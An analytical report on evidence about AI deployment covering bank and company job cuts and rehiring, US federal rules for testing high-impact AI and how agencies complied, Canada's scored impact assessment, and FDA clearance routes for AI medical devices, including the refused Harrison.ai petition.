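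Two thousand calls a week also looks like too little work for 45 jobs. If all 45 people worked 38 hours a week, each call would have to take 51 minutes of staff time. At 12 minutes a call, 2,000 calls would fill about 11 jobs. The bank may have had a better calculation, since the bot could also have shortened the calls it passed on, and some of the 45 may have worked part-time or done other things. Anyone who had seen the bank's figures could have checked whether this explained the difference.

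### Who holds the call records

The bank had the phone logs and overtime records, while the union had its members' stories and appealed for more on its website. People who answer such an appeal usually have a complaint, so their stories can't measure call volumes, but they can show that a claim needs checking, as they did here.

Checking the claim first would have cost the bank little. The bank took about three weeks to reverse its decision, a period that Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* calls a "review". Assuming the 45 roles cost A$80,000 a year each, keeping them for three more weeks would cost about A$208,000. Even if the bot had replaced them, the bank would have lost no more than that by showing the union its call counts first. A long dispute over every new tool would cost much more and could delay better service for customers.

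As with Shopify's hiring rule, the argument was about staffing, so nobody had a reason to look for dangerous errors, such as the bot mistaking a call about theft for a question about card limits. Even a fair hearing on redundancy wouldn't reveal such errors.

The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week helped the union because it was a specific claim that staff could dispute. Commonwealth Bank later cut about 300 jobs and then around 120 more. According to Henderson (2026), the bank said that these changes reflected evolving roles and skills, and that automation directly affected only six of the positions in the later round. That may well be accurate, but it gives an objector much less to check than the earlier figure. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament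 on those subjects in November 2026.

### Klarna and Ford

Press reports often group Commonwealth Bank with two other companies that supposedly changed their minds about AI. One is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, began hiring people so that customers could always reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, these remote workers were meant eventually to replace a few thousand outsourced agents.

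Siemiatkowski rejected headlines calling this a retreat, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him saying the company was giving AI more customer service work. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Finextra reported that Klarna also shrank from 5,000 employees to 3,800, mainly by not replacing people who left. Employees who leave by choice have no dismissal to contest, so nobody could demand proof of the 700 figure the way the Australian union did for the 2,000 figure.

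Ford's case is less of a reversal. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* describes the carmaker as rehiring engineers it had replaced with AI. Rogelberg's (2026) fuller account, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, mentions no such replacement. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some former employees and others from suppliers, to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that worked badly. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew.

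Ford then rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. The company credits people for much of the improvement, but it also uses more than 1,000 cameras for AI inspection in 33 plants. The ranking can't show how much people and AI each contributed, just as a fall in calls can't show what a bot did.

### What the rehiring surveys can show

Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, commissioned a survey of 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organizations in eight countries in early 2025. In Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), 39% said they had made people redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of those, 55%, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, admitted "wrong decisions" about the redundancies. Those decisions could include dismissing the wrong people or handling the dismissals badly, but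 Quartz reported that 55% had called the cuts themselves a mistake.

The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 1,365 hiring managers in Canada. Among those who had eliminated positions after implementing AI, 34% had since added the same or very similar roles back, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. For the United States, EMARKETER reports Robert Half's finding that 32% of hiring managers had cut a role "primarily due to AI" and later rehired for it or a similar one. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Canadian one is a share of managers who had made cuts, while the American one, as EMARKETER words it, is a share of all managers. If, for example, two in five Canadian managers had made such cuts, 34% of them would be about 14% of all managers, less than half the American figure.

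The sponsors have a financial interest in the answers. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and Orgvue earns money when companies plan redundancies more carefully. That interest can influence which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

A rehire also doesn't show that AI failed. In the Canadian survey, where managers could give several reasons, 38% of those who had reinstated positions said that AI needed more oversight than expected, and 38% said that business demand had grown. A company whose AI works perfectly may still need more people when its sales double. To learn whether cuts made because of AI go wrong more often than other cuts, researchers would have to compare the two, and neither Robert Half's nor Orgvue's published figures include that comparison.

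Managers' explanations for the original cuts are unreliable too. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, summarized by NJBIA, 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money problems. These surveys could therefore count a manager who blamed AI for a cut made to save money, then rehired when sales recovered, as someone who had expected too much of AI.

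## US federal agencies: rules for buying and using high-impact AI

Commonwealth Bank had to account for its voice bot only because a union objected. US federal agencies have stricter rules, at least on paper. When AI strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, an agency must produce evidence whether or not anyone complains, and must stop using the system if it can't.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the rules in two memoranda on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

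The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. In an announcement by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". But OMB kept many of the Biden administration's safeguards. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB merged the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels into one category, high-impact AI. The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, so whether an agency has to show anything under them depends on how its AI is classified.

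### How a use becomes high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. This includes effects on privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A model that scores loan applications is high-impact if a clerk approves everyone who scores above 70, but a spelling checker that corrects the clerk's letters is not. A tool that summarizes each application for a clerk, who then decides, may or may not be high-impact.

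OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The official doesn't need approval, though the chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and its reasons.

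The presumption therefore puts a burden of production on an official who wants to avoid the label. The official has to give reasons, but nobody has to find them convincing. The presumption also applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 areas, so an official can avoid it by concluding that the output isn't a principal basis, which is the point in dispute.

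OMB's two memos define high-impact AI differently, which adds to the uncertainty. M-25-22 defines it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. This is narrower than the principal-basis test in M-25-21, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. M-25-21 does specify that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

The chief AI officer, who can overrule the official, is responsible for both promoting AI across the agency and overseeing compliance with the safeguards. The officer therefore shares some goals with those who propose using AI.

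### The seven minimum practices

If a lending agency wants a model to flag loans for fraud investigation and accepts that the model is high-impact, it must carry out seven practices.

An agency that wants to use AI to flag fraudulent loans must test the model before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It could run the model on 100,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. If 2% were fraudulent, and the model catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones, it flags 1,600 fraudulent loans and 4,900 honest ones. About three-quarters of the flagged borrowers did nothing wrong, so the agency may decide to have an investigator review each file before it freezes anyone's money. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can query it and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results.

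The agency must also complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process, describes the data, estimates costs, and considers effects on privacy and civil rights. The assessment must also cover the effects of not using AI, so the agency can count the fraud it would miss by waiting. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the comments and signs, and can sign even if the reviewer objects.

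Once the model is running, the agency must monitor it for harm and changes in performance, and train the staff who use it. The agency must provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage if the system goes wrong. When appropriate, it must also let borrowers get a timely human review and appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment.

OMB doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases. An agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what is appropriate. The lending agency could document that three-quarters of its flags were wrong, accept the risk and proceed. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a wrongly flagged borrower can't use it to force the agency to do any testing.

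### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following it would, on balance, leave people less safe or their rights less protected, or would hamper the agency's critical work to an "unacceptable" degree. On the first ground, a hospital might argue that turning off a warning system during a long review would endanger patients. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, report it to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. A waiver therefore takes more work than deciding that the system isn't high-impact, which requires only a written notice and a published summary.

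Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration, and if the chief AI officer certifies them and records them centrally. People who may deal with the AI must also be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't say how large or long a pilot can be. The exemption makes sense because an agency often can't learn how a tool performs without trying it, but it means that people in a pilot bear the risk before the agency has the evidence.

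If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. For a new system, the default is therefore that people keep doing the task until the agency complies. However, agencies had 365 days to document the required practices, so a system already running in April 2025 could continue without that evidence until April 3, 2026.

### What vendors must show

Agencies buy much of their AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies disclosed how the system was developed. The agency bears the burden of proof, but it often has to get much of the evidence from the vendor.

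M-25-22 sets rules for contracts signed under solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and for renewals after that date. Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need to evaluate a system independently. Contracts must describe how the vendor tests its product, and can't forbid the agency from sharing the results internally. For high-impact uses, agencies should also require vendors to provide enough information to complete the impact assessment.

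When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has chosen itself, and OMB says the vendor should not have access to that data. Suppose the lending agency has 2,000 old loan files with known outcomes. A vendor that sees them can adjust its model until it gets those 2,000 right, which is weak evidence of how the model will do on new files. An agency can let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then monitor it closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable.

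Agencies have discretion over much of the rest. They must test competing products before choosing one, but only "to the greatest extent practicable", and they should seek realistic demonstrations where practicable. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new AI features. If an agency does neither, the vendor could replace the version that passed the test with one that nobody at the agency has tried, and the agency would have to notice the difference through its monitoring. The memorandum also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a consultant's chatbot.

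### What agencies reported at the deadline

Before the deadline, agencies had done little of the required paperwork. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, published in early 2026, lacked some required safeguard information. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, but the public had no way to tell.

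FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to document. The department filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements don't yet apply. If all four had been in use, it withdrew about 4% of its deployed high-impact tools.

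The Department of Labor identified one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot. Its other two high-impact uses had met some of the requirements, but the inventory included no information about an appeal process for either.

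NASA said its only high-impact use of AI had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that staff were still developing the monitoring protocols. Under the memorandum, NASA should have stopped using the system.

The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two tools deployed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for an AI records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements. Energy's change is easy to defend if staff use Copilot to draft emails and summarize meetings. If somebody uses it to rank job applicants, the label should depend on that task, not on the product.

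Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop describes one, also at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop's questions.

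Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay but not why undocumented tools could keep running. The memorandum makes each agency responsible for switching off its own high-impact tools that don't comply, and OMB relies on the agency's reports to find out whether it has.

### What Homeland Security changed in July

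The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The inventory listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and the department had generally filled in the entries on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

Other changes removed documented safeguards. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travelers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had described. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license-plate tool back to pilot status, although the department listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had said "in-progress". A real pilot would have had fewer users and an end date, so if officers kept using the tool as before,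 the change affected only the paperwork.

The department also reclassified one tool as high-impact, the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, which is used for screening. The TSA described the tool's safeguards. ICE retired two high-impact tools. One sorted job applicants' résumés. The other, the Hurricane Score, had been in use since February 2019 and rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to try to evade the authorities while their case was pending. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. The deadline may have prompted ICE to look at the tool again, but the retirement alone doesn't prove that it did.

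### Whether agencies relabel instead of testing

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies kept a high-impact label on 175 of those that Biden-era rules had flagged, or about 85%. Agencies downgraded the other 32 and upgraded eight that had not been flagged. The total number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3% as agencies reported many more uses.

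Some of the 32 downgrades are worrying. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded group includes tools that help triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Homeland Security used the same reasoning for ELITE, a Palantir tool that generates leads for immigration officers. According to FedScoop, the department argued that the tool produces only standardized address data, but that data can still affect whose doors officers knock on.

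Offices within one department also interpreted the test differently. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked its uses as high-impact while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis. The two offices may have reached opposite conclusions from similar facts.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. One planned tool would read the essays of applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The department didn't even list it as presumed high-impact. If the first cut eliminates an applicant, the decision seems to rest on the tool's output alone. The tool wasn't yet in use, so the department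 could still change the label.

The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog who doesn't run the programs, concluded that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Detecting fraudulent use of government services is one of the 15 uses on OMB's list. The pilot wasn't in the inventory, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses but agreed to create one. The pilot exemption might still have covered the program, but only if the chief AI officer had certified it.

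A wrong label can therefore last until someone outside the program checks it. But in early 2026, far more agencies were using tools with safeguard entries left blank or marked "in-progress" than had changed a label.

### Whether the duties slow useful tools

Testing also hurts people when it delays a useful tool. According to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone. Suppose an agency fills 2,400 posts a year and a screening tool would save ten days on each. Every month of testing would delay 200 hires by ten days each, adding 2,000 days of vacancies in total. If some of those posts involve processing disability claims, the public waits longer as well.

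The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, believed that agencies were applying the high-impact label too widely. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes OPM's August 2026 advice that most uses of AI to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or check files before an offer don't qualify. OPM argued that AI generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. For uses that remain high-impact, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* lets agencies either follow the practices or request a waiver, and includes an example of how to justify one.

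Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. A tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

Whether he or OPM is right depends on what the official does. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a proper review takes 15 minutes per file. Reviewing everyone takes 250 hours, so the AI saves little reading time. If the official reviews only the 100 people the AI ranked highest, the work takes 25 hours, but the AI alone has rejected the other 900. The ranking is then high-impact by OPM's own test, because the official skipped the review that would have exempted it.

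Staff cuts can also change whether a tool counts as high-impact after an agency has labeled it. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency that exempted a tool because officials reviewed its output would need to reconsider the label once those officials had left. M-25-21 allows the chief AI officer to do this but sets no schedule.

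Other obstacles seem to delay federal AI more than the seven practices do. Brookings, drawing partly on interviews with federal technologists, blames a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, procurement, funding and low public trust. Agencies also need a separate security authorization before they can run a system. One of the seven practices, collecting feedback, can still cause a long wait because federal law requires OMB to approve some surveys of the public in advance, which can take six to nine months.

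Nobody has published figures on how long the seven practices take, so the claim of delay is hard to test. OPM's complaint is evidence that the high-impact label deters agencies from using some tools, though OPM itself reminded agencies that the label doesn't prohibit anything. If officials treat it as a ban, shorter forms and shared test results would reduce the delay without leaving 900 rejected applicants outside the safeguards. M-25-21 already asks agencies to streamline approvals for similar uses.

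### Canada's scored questionnaire

Under the US rule, an agency decides whether a system is high-impact, and if it decides no, it avoids all seven practices. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, instead sets duties at four levels. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid the directive by arguing that a person makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, has suggested a similar test for the United States. In *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she told FedScoop that it is much easier to say whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one.

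A Canadian department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its topics include what the decision is about, whether its effects are reversible, how vulnerable the people affected are and what data the system uses. The answers earn points, and the system is placed in one of four levels based on its percentage of the maximum score. Each level covers about a quarter of the scale.

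The system can make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Outside experts must review systems at level II and above, and level IV requires more of them. A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for government administration. The department must publish the completed questionnaire.

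Safeguards can lower the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk gets a 15% deduction, so a system that starts at 55%, in level III, falls to level II. The system then needs less approval and, if the law permits, can decide cases without a person. The deduction gives the department a reason to consult experts and check its data for bias, whereas a US agency reduces its duties by arguing that the AI isn't a principal basis for its decision.

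Canadian departments still answer the questions themselves, and a department that wants a lower level can describe its safeguards generously. The fixed points may also put an unusual system at the wrong level, such as one that affects very few people but could ruin their lives. A score of 30% determines how much checking a system gets. It doesn't mean that the system makes few mistakes, and the department then has to find out how often it is wrong.

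## The FDA: what makers of AI medical devices must show before sale

US federal agencies judge most of their own AI tools, but a company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays has to convince an outside judge, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Without evidence, the device stays off the market.

The FDA decides only whether the company may sell the device. Hospitals then decide whether to buy it and how much of a task to hand over to it. In radiology, the software usually marks a suspicious spot or moves an urgent scan up the queue, and a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

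### Three routes to market

The most common route to market is named after section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, called the predicate device. Under the rules summarized in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, the maker can't sell the device until the FDA agrees that it is equivalent, and the predicate can't be a device that itself needed premarket approval.

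Premarket approval is the strictest route. The maker must show that the particular device is safe and effective, which often takes clinical trials. This route is for class III, the highest of three risk classes. But any new type of device starts in that class "regardless of the level of risk", as the FDA explains in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), so even the maker of a new low-risk device bears this burden until the FDA reclassifies the device.

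The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker must show that general controls, such as registration and quality rules, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with special controls written for that type of device if necessary. Once the FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for others, so competitors can build on the first maker's evidence.

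The FDA updated its public list of AI devices on September 4, 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), its device center's news log. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the list, of which 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters are for radiology. The true number of AI devices is probably higher because, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI terms and describes the list as incomplete.

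### What substantial equivalence asks

Suppose a company has written software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays for a radiologist. The company starts by finding a predicate, say a program that the FDA cleared for the same purpose four years ago. If the company wants its software to rule out a collapsed lung with no radiologist involved, the intended use is different and the older program can't serve as the predicate.

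Next, the company compares the technology. Differences are acceptable if they "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". A neural network can meet this condition when compared with a program built on hand-written rules, because reviewers can ask the same questions about both: how many collapsed lungs it finds, and how many healthy lungs it flags. In September 2026 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to chest X-ray software from the company DeepHealth that runs on a foundation model, a large general model adapted to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

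Then the company tests the software on X-rays that it didn't use for training, and a panel of experts decides what each one shows. If the predicate finds 90% of collapsed lungs and the new program finds 91% with no more false alarms, the company has a good case. It must also meet the special controls for that type of device. The FDA usually decides within 90 days of its own review time, but the median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs.

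Makers of radiology software that takes the 510(k) route may have to run a multi-reader multi-case study, so the route is often harder than Mesko suggests in writing that 510(k) devices need no new clinical trials. In such a study, a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the software. With 15 radiologists and 300 scans, that makes 9,000 readings, or 450 hours at three minutes each.

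But the maker doesn't have to show that patients live longer or recover faster, or that the predicate ever helped anyone. In a review of 691 cleared devices, summarized by IntuitionLabs, 1.6% cited data from a randomized trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. Those figures come from public summaries, which leave out most of what makers submit, so the FDA may have seen more. Missing outcome data wouldn't matter much for some software, such as a program that measures the heart as accurately as an expert, because doctors already know how to use that measurement. It matters more for a program that finds more suspicious spots, because the extra biopsies may or may not save lives.

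Comparing each device with the last one can also let standards slip. Suppose reviewers treat a shortfall of two percentage points as equivalent. If the original program finds 90% of collapsed lungs and each successor finds two points fewer, the fifth successor finds 80%. Reviewers would see the loss if they compared the fifth with the original or used a fixed minimum.

### IDx-DR, which diagnoses without a clinician

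In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, through the De Novo route, making it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system on the US market. Staff at a primary care office photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software checks the images for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The result is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. The office delegates the diagnosis to the software, since no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

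Since no radiologist or eye doctor would be there to correct the software, its maker had to show how accurate it was on its own. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They decided beforehand that the software had to detect more than 85% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those who didn't (its specificity). An outside reading center, not the company, determined who had the disease by grading more detailed images of the same eyes.

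Among the 819 participants whom the team could fully analyze, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both exceeded their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the 85% target. Specificity exceeded its target by a wider margin, with an interval from 88.3% to 92.7%.

About 24% of those participants had the disease. At that rate, about 240 of every 1,000 people tested would have it. The software would detect about 209 of them and miss the other 31, who would be told to come back in a year. It would also refer about 71 people without the disease to a specialist they don't need.

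Whether 31 misses are acceptable depends on what would have happened without the software. The FDA noted in 2018 that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. If that holds for these 240, about 120 cases would go undetected even if eye doctors made no mistakes, which is about four times as many as the software missed. This comparison assumes that the people the software refers to an eye doctor actually go. The trial didn't follow patients to learn whether they went or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

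Fixed targets protect against gradual drift from one predicate to the next, but only for the device that has to meet them. Later makers of similar retinal systems could name IDx-DR as their predicate and use the 510(k) pathway.

### Harrison.ai asks for an exemption

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells radiology AI, wanted the FDA to let makers with a record at the agency skip some of these steps. Its consultants filed a petition on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The FDA can exempt a type of class II (medium-risk) device from the 510(k) requirement if it decides that the submission isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness.

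The petition covered software that detects abnormalities, helps diagnose them, or does both, as well as triage software, which notifies doctors about urgent scans. A maker with one clearance for detection or diagnosis could launch other products of those kinds without a new submission. To do the same with triage software, it would need an earlier triage clearance. In exchange, the maker would have to monitor the product's performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, and sell only to sites that train their users. The existing special controls and quality rules would still apply.

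At present, a maker can't sell a device without convincing evidence. Under the petition, the maker would decide whether its own evidence was good enough, and the FDA would have to find a problem with a product already in hospitals.

Harrison.ai based its case on the harm done by waiting. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company wrote that radiologists in Sydney or London can use tools that detect hundreds of findings on a scan, while those in Chicago can't. It cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. In its petition, the company also cited a partial exemption the FDA granted in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, and appealed to a "try-first" culture for AI.

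Some of the frustration comes from the number of X-rays that testing requires. If a program finds about 90% of the cases of one condition, a maker needs about 138 X-rays that show the condition to measure that rate to within five percentage points. A tool that looks for 100 conditions could need up to 13,800. The total would be lower because one X-ray can show several conditions, but a rare condition may not appear 138 times even in the combined records of several hospitals. Harrison.ai's nine US clearances cover 13 conditions on chest X-rays and brain scans, while the company describes a comprehensive system as one that evaluates more than 100.

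Unusually, the law would also have treated the petition as granted if the FDA hadn't responded within 180 days, by April 20, 2026. A device maker that submits nothing stays off the market, but the FDA's missing this deadline would have let a whole group of devices onto the market without anyone having found Harrison.ai's evidence convincing. A deadline like this stops a regulator from ignoring a request, but it also means that an overworked office could change the safety rules by missing a date.

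### What radiologists said

Harrison.ai counted 48 comments to the FDA and saw broad agreement in them that the United States was falling behind other countries. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the comments opposed the petition. The two accounts are compatible, since a radiologist may want better tools and still want the FDA to check them.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover more than small updates and let entirely new products, including ones with novel designs or data sources, into clinical use without review.

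The American College of Radiology, a professional association with more than 40,000 members, asked its members about the petition. *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) reports their worry that the work of checking the software would move from makers and the FDA to hospitals. No one pays a radiology practice to validate AI, and a small practice would have to rely on the maker's claims. Buyers would also lose the summaries that makers file with a 510(k), the main public source on how a device performed in testing. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted makers to report to an independent national registry and publish a summary of each exempt product.

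### Why the FDA refused

The FDA turned the petition down on April 1, 2026, 19 days before the deadline. It gave several reasons. The main one was that a 510(k) clearance shows that one device matched one predicate, but not that the company's methods were good, that it would use them again, or that they would suit a different product. The FDA also noted that the holder of a clearance may have no experience with the way the device was developed.

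Of the 740 companies with an authorized AI device at the end of 2025, 502 had only one, according to a Cureus study summarized in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The count covers all of medicine, not just the groups in the petition, but a rule that asked for one earlier clearance would have relied on very little history for many companies.

The FDA also objected to treating the types of software as interchangeable. Testing whether a program finds a spot is different from testing whether it can judge how suspicious a spot is after a doctor points it out. Experience with one lung condition may not carry over to another, because the maker needs new data and a new way of establishing who really has the disease.

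The petition argued that radiologists would notice if a changed product performed worse, since they see the images too. The FDA answered that the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has misled someone. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

Missed cancers are even harder to notice. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 50 have cancer, and its software finds 90% of the cancers. A new version finds only 80%. The clinic may learn about a missed cancer a year or more later, when the woman feels a lump. Ten or more misses among a year's 50 cancers would be a reasonable alarm, because the old version would miss that many only about 2% of the time. But the new version would miss that many in only 56% of years, so even a clinic that eventually traced every cancer would have little better than an even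 chance of noticing the decline from the first year's cases. A registry that pooled many clinics would do much better.

The FDA also objected that the petition left makers to judge how risky their products were and which monitoring plan would be enough, and gave the agency no way to evaluate individual plans.

### The submissions that all went on hold

According to Carey, the FDA also looked at one group of detection and diagnosis devices over several years, and every 510(k) in the group that it eventually cleared had first gone on hold. Carey says the reasons always included problems with the testing method or results, and that many of the makers already had a clearance for this kind of software. Harrison.ai reports testing problems in "most cases" rather than all, and describes the group as submissions filed, whether or not the FDA cleared them.

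The FDA took the finding as evidence that makers with experience still get testing wrong, while Harrison.ai took it to mean that the FDA's expectations "merit a closer look". A rate of 100% is consistent with both readings, because it doesn't separate careful makers from careless ones.

It would be more informative to know what happened after each hold. If makers mostly reran a calculation and then sold the same product, the holds delayed patients' access with little benefit. If makers had to fix the software or drop a condition it couldn't detect reliably, the holds served the purpose of the review. Harrison.ai suggested that the FDA track how often makers narrow their products in response to its feedback. The company suspects that this narrowing keeps useful tools from patients, but the same records could show that the FDA was right to insist.

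### Harrison.ai's reply and what changed afterwards

Harrison.ai shifted its argument from whether makers should submit evidence to what evidence they should submit. It backed proposals from the public comments to accept tests of the software alone instead of multi-reader studies, to count data from hospitals abroad, and to treat saving doctors time as a benefit in its own right.

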